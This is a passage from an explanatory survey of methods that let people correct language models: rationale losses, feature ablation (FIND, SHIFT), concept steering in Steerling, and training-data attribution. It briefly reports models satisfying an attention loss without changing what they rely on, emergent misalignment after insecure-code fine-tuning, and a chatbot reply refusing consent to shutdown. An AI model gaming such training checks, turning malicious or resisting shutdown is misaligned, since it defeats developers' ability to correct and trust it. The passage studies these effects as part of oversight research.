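| Ordinary loss on top attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Ordinary loss on gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 91.1 |
| Strict limit on top attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 90.6 |
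| Strict limit on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.6 |
| Strict limit on gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 75.8 |

When the loss was applied to top attention, agreement measured by top attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement measured by ALTI rose by 5.5 points, and the other three methods showed almost no change. Training had raised the targeted score without much change in the words the model relied on.

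This is possible because each layer of a transformer mixes information between positions. By the time the soup review reaches the last layer, the numbers at the position of "cold" also contain information about the waiter. The last layer can put all its attention on "cold", exactly as the rationale requires, and still base its answer on the waiter. When Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer, only the last layer had changed. (The same worry applies to rewards read from a model's activations.)

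XMD scores words with gradients, which depend on the whole network, so it is harder to satisfy the explanation loss by changing only one layer. In the ordinary setup, though, training with a loss on gradient × input raised agreement by that same measure only from 50.7 to 53.8. The developers chose the training settings by classification performance, and those settings left the explanation loss well above the lowest value the model could reach. The more likely problem for an XMD user is therefore that marking words has little effect. Raising λ would enforce the markings more strongly, but in these experiments a lower explanation loss came with a higher classification loss.

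Ferreira and colleagues then set a limit on the explanation loss, close to the best value that a model trained only on explanations could reach, and minimised the classification loss within that limit rather than adding the two losses. When they applied this to rollout or gradient × input, the explanations from all the methods changed, so these models probably did rely more on the marked words, but they also classified worse. With rollout, F1 fell by 1.4 points on Movies, by about two points or more on the other unseen collections, and by 3.3 points on SST itself. With gradient × input, average F1 on Movies dropped to 75.8, and scores varied very widely between seeds.

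Words outside the rationale often matter, which may explain the loss of accuracy. In "The soup was cold but the waiter was lovely", an annotator would probably mark "cold" or "lovely" and leave out "but", though "but" affects how a reader weighs the two halves.

These results do not rule out XMD's approach. A limit close to the minimum is extreme, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest looking for a better balance. They tested only sentiment and only one pretrained model. They also required the model to match a complete rationale. An XMD user may want to remove just one misleading word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and that should leave the model freer to use everything else. XMD's hate speech experiment comes closest to testing single-word removal on a pretrained model, and its results were mixed.

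The finding means that new highlighting can't confirm that retraining fixed the classifier, particularly if the highlighting comes from the attribution method used in training. The manager would learn more by editing reviews, for example by changing "lovely" to "rude" in a dozen complaints about food and checking whether the classifier's answers still change.

Choosing between retrained models by how well they agree with rationales would also be risky. Ferreira and colleagues found no link between this agreement and F1 on unfamiliar reviews. F1 on SST did not predict F1 on those reviews either, so a developer who wants a model for restaurant reviews has to test it on restaurant reviews.

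### Differences between tasks and models

Most of this evidence concerns sentiment and a single model. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens ran a broader comparison in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025). They added a loss on last-layer attention to four small models: BERT and ModernBERT, which read text in both directions, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read from left to right as chatbots do. They trained each model on 14 versions of six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech, recognising arguments and detecting whether a sentence names a person or a place, with three seeds for every combination.

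| Model | Average F1 rose | Rose consistently |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

"Consistently" means that an interval estimated from the three runs lay entirely above the untreated model's result. Only ten of the 56 combinations met this criterion, and the intervals are rough because they come from three runs.

Rationales helped most when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data, such as the minimum wage. They raised its F1 by 14%, compared with 1% when the training and test topics were the same. Marked words ought to help with unfamiliar topics, since a model trained only on labels can learn a topic's vocabulary instead of the signs of an argument. However, neither of the left-to-right models improved on this task. Kamp and colleagues applied the loss to last-layer attention.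 Ferreira and colleagues found that a model could satisfy this version of the loss without relying on the marked words, so even BERT's improvement may have another cause.

They also wanted to know in advance which rationales would help. A common measure is *sufficiency*, the probability of the correct label given the whole text minus its probability given only the rationale. Suppose the soup review should be "negative", and the classifier gives that label 25% for the full text but 85% for the words "soup cold" alone. The sufficiency is 0.25 − 0.85 = −0.60, which means the rest of the review pulls the model away from the right answer. A value near zero means the model gives much the same answer from the rationale alone.

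Kamp and colleagues expected low sufficiency values to identify the rationales most worth training on, but they found no reliable link. Where sufficiency was related to correct answers on individual texts, correct answers mostly went with high values, contrary to their prediction. They concluded that sufficiency mainly measures how the surrounding words interact with the rationale, and it gives a developer little help in deciding which examples to have marked.

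Several people had marked words in each text of the hate speech data. Kamp and colleagues compared training on every word that anyone had marked with training on only the words that everyone had marked. The larger set mostly gave better results, so a team using XMD might do well to combine clicks from several people and keep the words that only some of them marked.

### Generative models

XMD handles only classifiers. To correct a chatbot in the same way, a user would have to say which earlier words should matter for each word of the answer.

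Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, do this with models of up to 8 billion parameters. People write a few examples that link words in an answer to the words that justify them. In a sum about eagles, for instance, the total of 65 depends on the counts 20, 15 and 30. An assistant language model follows the examples to mark the rest of the training data. For each generated token, the software then calculates the average attention on the marked tokens, C, and on all the other tokens, N, and adds a penalty to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

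penalty = max(0, α − C/N)

If C is 0.06 and N is 0.04, the ratio C/N is 1.5. With α = 2, the penalty is 0.5, and it disappears once the marked tokens receive twice as much attention as the others. This requirement is looser than matching a rationale exactly, because the model may still use unmarked words. The attention is averaged over all layers, so changing the last layer alone would do little to meet the requirement. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

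Han and colleagues built an artificial test in which a model predicts cancer risk from a list of attributes that includes a misleading clue. In the training data, clothing size correlates with body weight, but only weight affects the risk. In the hardest test questions, that correlation no longer holds. On one version of the test, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 64.5% to 90.5%. On five ordinary sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, with no planted clue, the average gain was 1.56%. The penalty seems to help most when somebody already knows which clue is false, as an XMD user does after finding one.

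*Learning to Focus* (2025) automates the marking. It uses gradients to find distracting tokens and masks them while a smaller model learns from a larger one. Annotators no longer have to mark words, but this also means that a person has no chance to object.

Two further projects train the model to describe its reasons more accurately, instead of trying to change them. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used preference training on pairs of explanations chosen by how well they matched the model's attribution scores. The explanations became more consistent with the scores, and the answers stayed as accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data improved consistency much less.

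*Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) uses counterfactual tests to determine whether a user's suggestion influenced a model's answer, and trains the model to report this. Before training, the chatbot Qwen3-8B answered "none" for 97–98% of the suggestions that had influenced it. After training, its reports reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5. A chatbot trained this way might report that it called the soup review positive because of the waiter, but it would still call the review positive.

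## FIND, SHIFT and concept ablation: switching off features a person rejects

When an XMD user rejects the word "waiter", retraining penalises the classifier for relying on it, but the new version may still do so. Switching off a feature is stricter. A person inspects a feature inside the network and decides that the model should not use it, and the developers then hold its value at zero so that it can no longer influence the answer. However, other features may still carry the same information, and people may reject the wrong features.

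### FIND: word clouds for thirty features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked online workers to judge the features of small text classifiers. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer. Each had 30 features that responded to phrases of two, three or four words, and a final layer combined the 30 values into a probability for each class:

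p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of feature values, W holds the weight of each feature for each class, and b holds a constant for each class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies Q and W entry by entry. To disable the seventh feature, the developers set the seventh column of Q to zero. They then retrain W and b on the original data, with Q and the rest of the network frozen. The saved classifier includes Q and the retrained W and b, so this is a correction to the weights.

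Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each feature from a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it, with the strongest phrases in the largest print. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". The workers chose the class that the phrases suggested, or answered that the phrases could belong to either. If the majority's answer differed from the class that the feature supported in W, the developers disabled the feature. They trained three classifiers per task with different seeds, which made 90 features to judge.

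A first experiment tested whether such judgements match a feature's usefulness. The researchers trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and sorted the features into three groups of ten by the workers' ratings. Disabling the lowest-rated ten raised F1 from 73.2 to 74.3, while disabling the highest-rated ten lowered it to 67.6. On a task with four product categories, even the lowest-rated features were slightly useful, since disabling them lowered F1 from 82.9 to 82.1.

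The ratings were much less informative for LSTMs, another older type of network, where disabling the middle group did more harm than disabling the top group. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds shown to the workers misrepresented what LSTM features do.

### When a feature is half right

The researchers then used FIND on two classifiers with a gender bias. One read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the other labelled online messages as abusive or not. They measured bias by adding up how far the error rate for each gender was from the overall rate. If a classifier wrongly labels 10% of all harmless messages as abusive, but 5% of those that mention men and 20% of those that mention women, the false-positive gap is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The false-negative gap is calculated the same way from abusive messages labelled as harmless.

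| Task | Who judged the features | Disabled, of 30 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 95.0 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Online workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 93.4 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 93.3 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 78.3 |
| Abusive or not | Online workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 77.0 |
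| Abusive or not | One annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 74.3 |

The workers' answers reduced the bias in the first task and increased it in the second. The instructions told them not to treat gender words as evidence for either class, but many features mixed gender with something relevant, such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably answered that the first phrase suggests a surgeon and the second is abusive, so those features stayed. Retraining probably gave these features more weight, because a dozen others had been removed.

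The researchers therefore asked one annotator to apply a stricter rule, which they called "brutal", and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word. This lowered both gaps in both tasks but reduced F1 in abuse detection by four points. When they tested the abuse classifiers on Wikipedia comments, the stricter rule left the false-positive gap close to its original value.

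In their later survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that FIND worked better on significant bugs than on less obvious ones, and give gender bias in abuse detection as their example of a significant bug. The surgeon and nurse task would have been a better example, because in abuse detection the workers made the bias worse.

The researchers' example of a less obvious bug is a change in the kind of product under review. The classifier had learned sentiment from clothing reviews, and the researchers disabled six of its features based on the workers' answers. One responded to "my ... year old", which is common in happy reviews of children's clothes but is weak evidence of quality. On music reviews, F1 rose only from 69.5 to 70.1 because most of the features were already sound.

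FIND did better on the task from the LIME experiment, telling Christian from atheist newsgroup messages. After the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features, F1 fell from 85.3 to 82.8 on the newsgroups but rose from 73.1 to 79.9 on the separate collection of websites. The researchers had stripped the headers and footers before training, but this simple cleaning was not enough, because the classifiers picked up the names of people in the messages instead, such as Keith and Schneider.

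Neither debugging experiment compared the workers' choices with 12 or 14 features chosen at random, so some of the change may come from having a smaller model. The number of features is a more serious limit, because BERT has 768 before its final layer, about 26 times as many as these classifiers. People also can't split a feature that has learned both a useful pattern and a harmful one.

### SHIFT: judging only the features that matter

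A sparse autoencoder gives a person narrower features to judge, but far more of them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which first calculates which features affect the classifier's answers, so that a person has fewer to judge.

SHIFT was tested on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that looked only at gender would get every training example right. It would get only half the examples right on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

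The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It averaged the activations over all the words in a biography, at the second-to-last layer, and predicted the profession from the result. SHIFT then had four steps:

1. The software estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so it used integrated gradients, with ten points between the feature's real value and zero. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
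2. Marks and colleagues inspected the 67 themselves. For each, they looked at texts that activated the feature strongly and at the words it made more or less likely. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They rejected one that responded to words about women and promoted "husband" and "née". In total they rejected 55.
3. They set those 55 features to zero whenever the model ran.
4. They trained the probe again on the same one-sided biographies.

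The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in per cent. The gender column shows accuracy when the answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe limited to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
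| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with the probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Switching off the features removed most of the bias, and retraining recovered some of the accuracy lost in doing so. Retraining didn't bring the bias back, even though it used the same biographies that had caused it. With the gender features held at zero, the probe had little left to learn from except the profession. The retrained probe did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used.

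The other rows show how much the human judgement helped. For the keyword version, the researchers listed 20 words such as "hospital" and "faculty", and the probe's only input was each biography's similarity to those words. In the two rows with gender labels, software used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender. People reading the features without that data matched the software on overall accuracy and did much better for the worst group.

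Marks and colleagues also planned to try SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. In a separate test, machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential features and neurons for this task, giving the features an average of 81.5 out of 100 and the neurons 36.0. The later work at Goodfire and Anthropic that found neurons easier to interpret used much larger models, so the neuron version might work better in models of that size.

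SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows in advance what the classifier relies on. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the people judging the features had planted the fault themselves. Someone who knows that gender is the problem could also delete "he", "she" and first names from the biographies and retrain the classifier, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The autoencoders also left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a person can't inspect or reject anything in that part.

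Retraining the probe makes a lasting change to the classifier's weights. The language model's own weights stay the same, so the software has to attach the autoencoders and zero the 55 features on every run.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning avoids the permanent attachment. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, a group that includes Marks, proposed it in 2025. They remove unwanted directions from the activations while the model trains, then use the finished model in the normal way. The formula extends the one for removing a single direction to several at once:

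h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Uᵀh measures how far the activations extend along each direction, and multiplying the result by U gives the part of the activations to subtract. Suppose h is (3, 1), with 3 for food and 1 for staff, and the manager wants to remove staff. Then U is the single column (0, 1), and h′ is (3, 0).

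The later layers receive h′, so the loss no longer depends on the staff direction at that point in the network. Training therefore has nothing to gain from strengthening it. Once the developers take the projection away, the direction is available to the model again, but the new behaviour hasn't been built on it. This is a correction to the weights. (Preventative steering, a related method, adds an unwanted direction during training instead of removing it.)

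The researchers took candidate directions from sparse autoencoder features, or fine-tuned the model normally once and found the main directions in which its activations had moved. People read the texts associated with each candidate and chose which directions to remove. The researchers also tried having a language model choose.

Their main test was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Removing the chosen directions during fine-tuning, without changing the training data, made such answers about ten times rarer, and the model still learned the coding task. This is the most useful of the three results for chatbot developers, because the unwanted behaviour appears in situations the training data do not cover, and nobody can label examples of a problem they haven't thought of.

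The other two tasks were multiple-choice exercises in which an unintended rule always gave the right answer during training. The method also helped on these, but some versions of the exercise still produced models that followed the unintended rule. The method can only remove what somebody has found and recognised. If the model also represents the concept along a direction that nobody chose to ablate, training can still use that direction.

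The restaurant's engineers might try the method if their five thousand labelled reviews nearly always pair good service with good food. They would remove the direction for praise of staff, fine-tune the classifier, and test it on reviews like the one about the soup. But some reviews are only about the service, and a classifier that never learned from praise of staff might do badly on those.

### Models built with named concepts

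All three methods start with a network whose features nobody chose and interpret those features afterwards. With *concept bottleneck models*, developers choose the concepts first, then train the network to detect them and to calculate its answer from them. A person who disagrees with a detected concept can change its value directly.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied this design to language models that write protein sequences, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to ordinary text. If the user sets the neuron for "sport" to a high value, the model should write about sport. These neurons detected the concept in a prompt almost as well as a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned only for that task, with a gap of less than one percentage point.

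The largest example is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It is a *diffusion* language model, which starts with a block of blank positions and fills them in over several steps instead of always writing from left to right.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator model then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. It labelled whole passages, so Steerling learned that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word.

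Just before the output, Steerling splits the activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the model detects that concept. The second, u, is the same sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model found by itself. The third, ε, is the remainder. The score of each possible output word is a weighted sum of the numbers in all three parts, so the software can calculate exactly how much each part contributed. For example, a score of 2.0 for "negative" might consist of 1.2 from named concepts, 0.5 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the remainder.

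The arithmetic is exact by definition, because ε is the difference between h and the other terms, so it would be exact even if the concepts described the text badly. The remainder ε needs to be small, and during training the software randomly drops it so that the model learns to work without it. Madsen and colleagues also measure the share of the score that comes from concepts, which would be 85% here. That includes unnamed concepts; the named ones, the only ones a user can look up, account for 60%.

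They report that this design has only small drawbacks. The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### Adjusting concepts in Steerling and Clarity

To strengthen a concept, the software adds the concept's direction to the activations at the positions that are still blank. It adjusts the strength for each concept, so that one setting has a similar maximum effect on the output words for all of them. To suppress a concept, it subtracts the direction and also lowers the scores of words associated with it:

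new score of word v = old score − s × max(0, aᵥ)

Here aᵥ is how closely the word's output weights align with the concept, and s is the strength. The max(0, …) restricts the change to words whose weights align positively with the concept. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted aᵥ without this restriction, suppressing a concept about publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

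The Steerling paper overstates its case when it says that control without prompts is not possible in other existing models. People can already steer other models this way on Neuronpedia, and the paper itself cites earlier work that does it. Steerling differs in that its concept directions are parameters the model uses, whereas steering an ordinary model relies on directions estimated after training.

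Clarity is Guide Labs' chatbot for people who don't write code. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced it in June as an invitation-only preview running an instruction-following version of Steerling. A panel beside each answer lists the concepts behind it, and clicking a passage shows only the concepts for that passage. A steering button opens a search box where the user can, for example, type "marine", pick "Marine Sea Life" from the results, choose to amplify or suppress it, and compare the new answer with the old one. With search, users don't need to read all 33,000 concepts, but they have to guess which name covers their problem.

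In Plant and Guo's main example, Clarity describes a computer scientist as a man. After they suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description is gender-neutral. They conclude that the chatbot is now more trustworthy for hiring, but this doesn't follow. Lowering the scores of gendered words would produce a neutral description even if the model still preferred male applicants. Testing for that preference would require giving the model matched applications from men and women.

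Guide Labs has published two larger tests. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and another language model scored the 2,000 texts. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The quality scores go above 1, so if both scores use the same scale, 0.783 is a moderate result, not a 78% success rate.

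Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tries to prevent harmful answers by either suppressing the concepts active in them or copying in the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that". Harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The company says this beats fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a Llama, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The post gives no results for harmless requests. Copying the values of a refusal into every conversation would block most useful answers as well as the harmful ones, so a product would also need a way to recognise which requests to refuse.

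An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), was less favourable. It tried to correct errors in Steerling-8B, by replacing its concept values with chosen ones, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary chatbot. It concluded that such methods could not correct the errors, even though the models' internal representations were nearly perfect. The study describes Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical, although Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. In March 2026, the date of the study, the public Steerling could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions, which may account for some of the failures.

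### Whether a concept edit can be permanent

Guide Labs presents concept edits as settings for a running model. Madsen and colleagues state that steering works "without updating any weights", and Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also says users can steer the model at inference without retraining. In the Python package, the developer passes a number for each concept with the request, such as 2.0 to amplify it or −1.0 to suppress it. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, calls it "an inference-only release" and says that users can fine-tune the model but that the package has no code for this. None of these sources describes a way to save a concept edit into the weights.

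An engineer who has the weights could still make part of the edit permanent, as with an ordinary steering direction, by storing the amounts subtracted from the word scores as constants in the output layer. Under the published formula, deleting the concept's direction from the file would not change the output, because the model calculates the remainder ε as whatever the concepts leave out, so ε would then include the deleted part.

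## Tracing an output to training examples and correcting the data

The researchers who tested SHIFT had deliberately made their training data one-sided, so they knew what was wrong with them. Developers usually notice a fault without knowing which training examples caused it. *Training-data attribution* scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. The developer can then read the highest-scoring examples, correct the bad ones and retrain the model.

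### What if the example had been absent?

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines a training example's contribution to a prediction as how the prediction would change if the example had been missing from the training set. Suppose the restaurant's engineers have fine-tuned a classifier on five thousand labelled reviews. To measure every review's contribution directly, they would have to train five thousand more classifiers, each with one review missing.

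*Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model. The software calculates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted very slightly more, and uses this to predict what would happen without it. With n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on the output by about

(1/n) × g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training examples. If the two gradients are 2 and 3 and H is 6, the result is 2 × 3 / 6 / 1,000 = 0.001. Removing the example would raise the loss on this output slightly, so the example made the output more likely. If the other examples constrained the weight less and H were 1.5, the effect would be four times as large.

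The formula assumes that training has reached the best possible weights and that the loss has a single lowest point. Koh and Liang found that its predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Language models meet neither assumption. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that for neural networks the estimates poorly match the results of retraining. They interpret the scores as describing how the model would respond to a small change near its present weights.

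### TracIn: following the training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, estimates how much the loss on an output fell each time the model trained on a given example. For a small training step, the fall is roughly the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, times the product of the example's gradient and the output's gradient. Nobody saves the weights after every step, so the practical version uses a few *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training:

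score = Σ ηᵢ × gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(output)

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and there are two checkpoints. At the first, the training review has the gradient (2, 1) and the output "positive" has the gradient (1, 2), so their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. At the second, the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the dot product is 3. The score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. If the model trained on the review once before each checkpoint, this training lowered the loss on "positive" by about 0.7, enough to double the word's probability. Garima and colleagues call an example with a positive score a *proponent* and one with a negative score an *opponent*, because training on the latter made the output less likely.

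Influence functions and TracIn treat duplicate training examples differently. If the training data contain the same review twice, deleting one copy changes the model little, so an influence function gives each copy a low score. TracIn credits both copies because the model learned from both.

TracIn's weak point is the choice of checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that using gradients from only a few checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones.

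They also used TracIn to look for wrong labels. A mislabelled example is often a strong proponent of itself, because the model can learn that answer from little else in the data. They gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of small photographs, trained a classifier and ranked the photographs by how strongly each was a proponent of itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, whereas influence functions and another method found fewer than half in their first 20%. A person would still have to check the list, because unusual examples with correct labels can also rank high.

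### The cost for a language model

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. The software also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient has one number per weight.

Grosse and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic, used several approximations to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. They used only the feed-forward weights and searched only a fraction of the training text, in some cases a shortlist of passages that shared distinctive words with the output. They also calculated each passage's gradient once and reused it for dozens of outputs.

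One of these outputs was a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks the crew to stay. Influence was spread over many passages instead of a few, so deleting one document is unlikely to fix a behaviour.

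Methods that use fewer computing resources are less accurate. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that offers several methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and compared the methods' scores with the results of retraining. The table gives the average correlation over 50 outputs, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The figures for computing resources come from EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation*.

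| Method | What it uses | Cost, in training runs | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 3–5 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | Not stated | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | About 1–2 | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | About 1–2 | 0.18 |

A list from one of the methods that need less compute can suggest which training examples to read first, but it is weak evidence that any particular example caused the output. MAGIC gives far better evidence, but it has to run the training itself. Models such as Llama and Qwen come without intermediate checkpoints, so developers can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning of these models.

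Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model, using it to identify the tokens that had taught the model about biological hazards. When they retrained the model without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest, its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

The newest library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026), handles larger models. Its speed test ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end graphics processors and only 512 training passages. Liu, Zhou and colleagues checked accuracy against retraining on models with up to 7 billion parameters, again with 512 passages. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied TrackStar to a far larger dataset, the Dolma3 pretraining collection, to study which regions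 of it contribute to social reasoning. The study scored groups of documents and checked selected groups by making the model unlearn them.

### Similar text and causes

A quicker approach is to search the training data for the words the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It is fast because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool finds the longest exact match starting at each word of the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten documents for each. At launch, it covered three OLMo models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

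For example, OLMo generates the phrase "was built for the 1962 World Fair" about the Space Needle. The tool highlights the phrase and lets the user open a document that contains it, often with a link to the original web page. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

A matching document may have had no effect, because the model could have learned the same phrase from a thousand others. A document can also have an effect without sharing any wording, like the scene with Hal. A matching document can even make the output less likely. Suppose the restaurant's training data include "The soup was cold but the waiter was charming", labelled "negative". A text search for the soup review would rank this example first, although it made the wrong answer, "positive", less likely. The wrong answer might instead come from hundreds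 of reviews that praise both the staff and the food.

Exact matching also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on program code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on excerpts of 7 tokens but much worse on excerpts longer than 15, because each renamed variable interrupts a match. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral questions, 86% of the matching words were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains part of the difference, but a user who wants to know where a judgement came from will find little matching text in the decision.

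### Comparing the sources of two answers in LLM Attributor

*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a Python library that provides a notebook interface for influence scores on models the user has fine-tuned. It computes the scores with DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. Because the order of the training examples affects the gradients, the library reshuffles them during training, saves a checkpoint each time and uses each example's median score across the checkpoints.

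The user selects words in a generated text using the mouse. The Main View then lists the two training examples with the highest scores for those words and the two with the lowest, and the user can extend each list to ten. Clicking an example opens its full text and details such as its web address. The view also shows keywords from these examples and a histogram of the scores for the whole training set beside the lists.

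The Comparison View does the same for two texts side by side. The user can create the second text by editing the model's answer, then explore why the model wrote one phrase and not another. The restaurant's engineers could compare the training reviews behind "positive" with those behind "negative".

Lee and colleagues illustrate the library with two invented users. One of them, Megan, has fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B-Chat on articles about disasters. The model often blames the 2023 Hawaii wildfires on "directed-energy weapons", a conspiracy theory, though it sometimes answers "dry weather". In the Comparison View, the top training example for the weapons answer is a social media post spreading the theory, while the top examples for dry weather are mostly about other events. Megan deletes the post, adds reliable articles about the fires and fine-tunes the model again. The model then consistently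 gives the right cause. Because she made both changes at once, the example does not show whether deleting the post mattered.

The other user, Louis, is preparing a finance course and wants to check the model's definition of an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. He finds a training example that gives the same definition and concludes that the answer is correct. OLMoTrace's developers warn against this inference, because a false statement in the training data would have matched just as well.

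The paper has no user study. It also describes no way to edit the training data in the interface, so Megan has to change the dataset and start the training herself.

### Where a person's judgement comes in

An influence score shows how strongly an example affected an output, but somebody has to decide whether that effect was wanted. Suppose the engineers look up the reviews behind the answer "positive" for the cold soup. What they should do before retraining the model depends on what they find:

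- One review complains about inedible food but has the label "positive". They *relabel* it.
- Another is an advertisement that someone posted as a review. They *delete* it.
- Several hundred are correct but say much the same about friendly staff. They *reweight* them, so that each counts for less in training.
- None describes bad food served by pleasant staff. They write or collect such reviews and *add* them.

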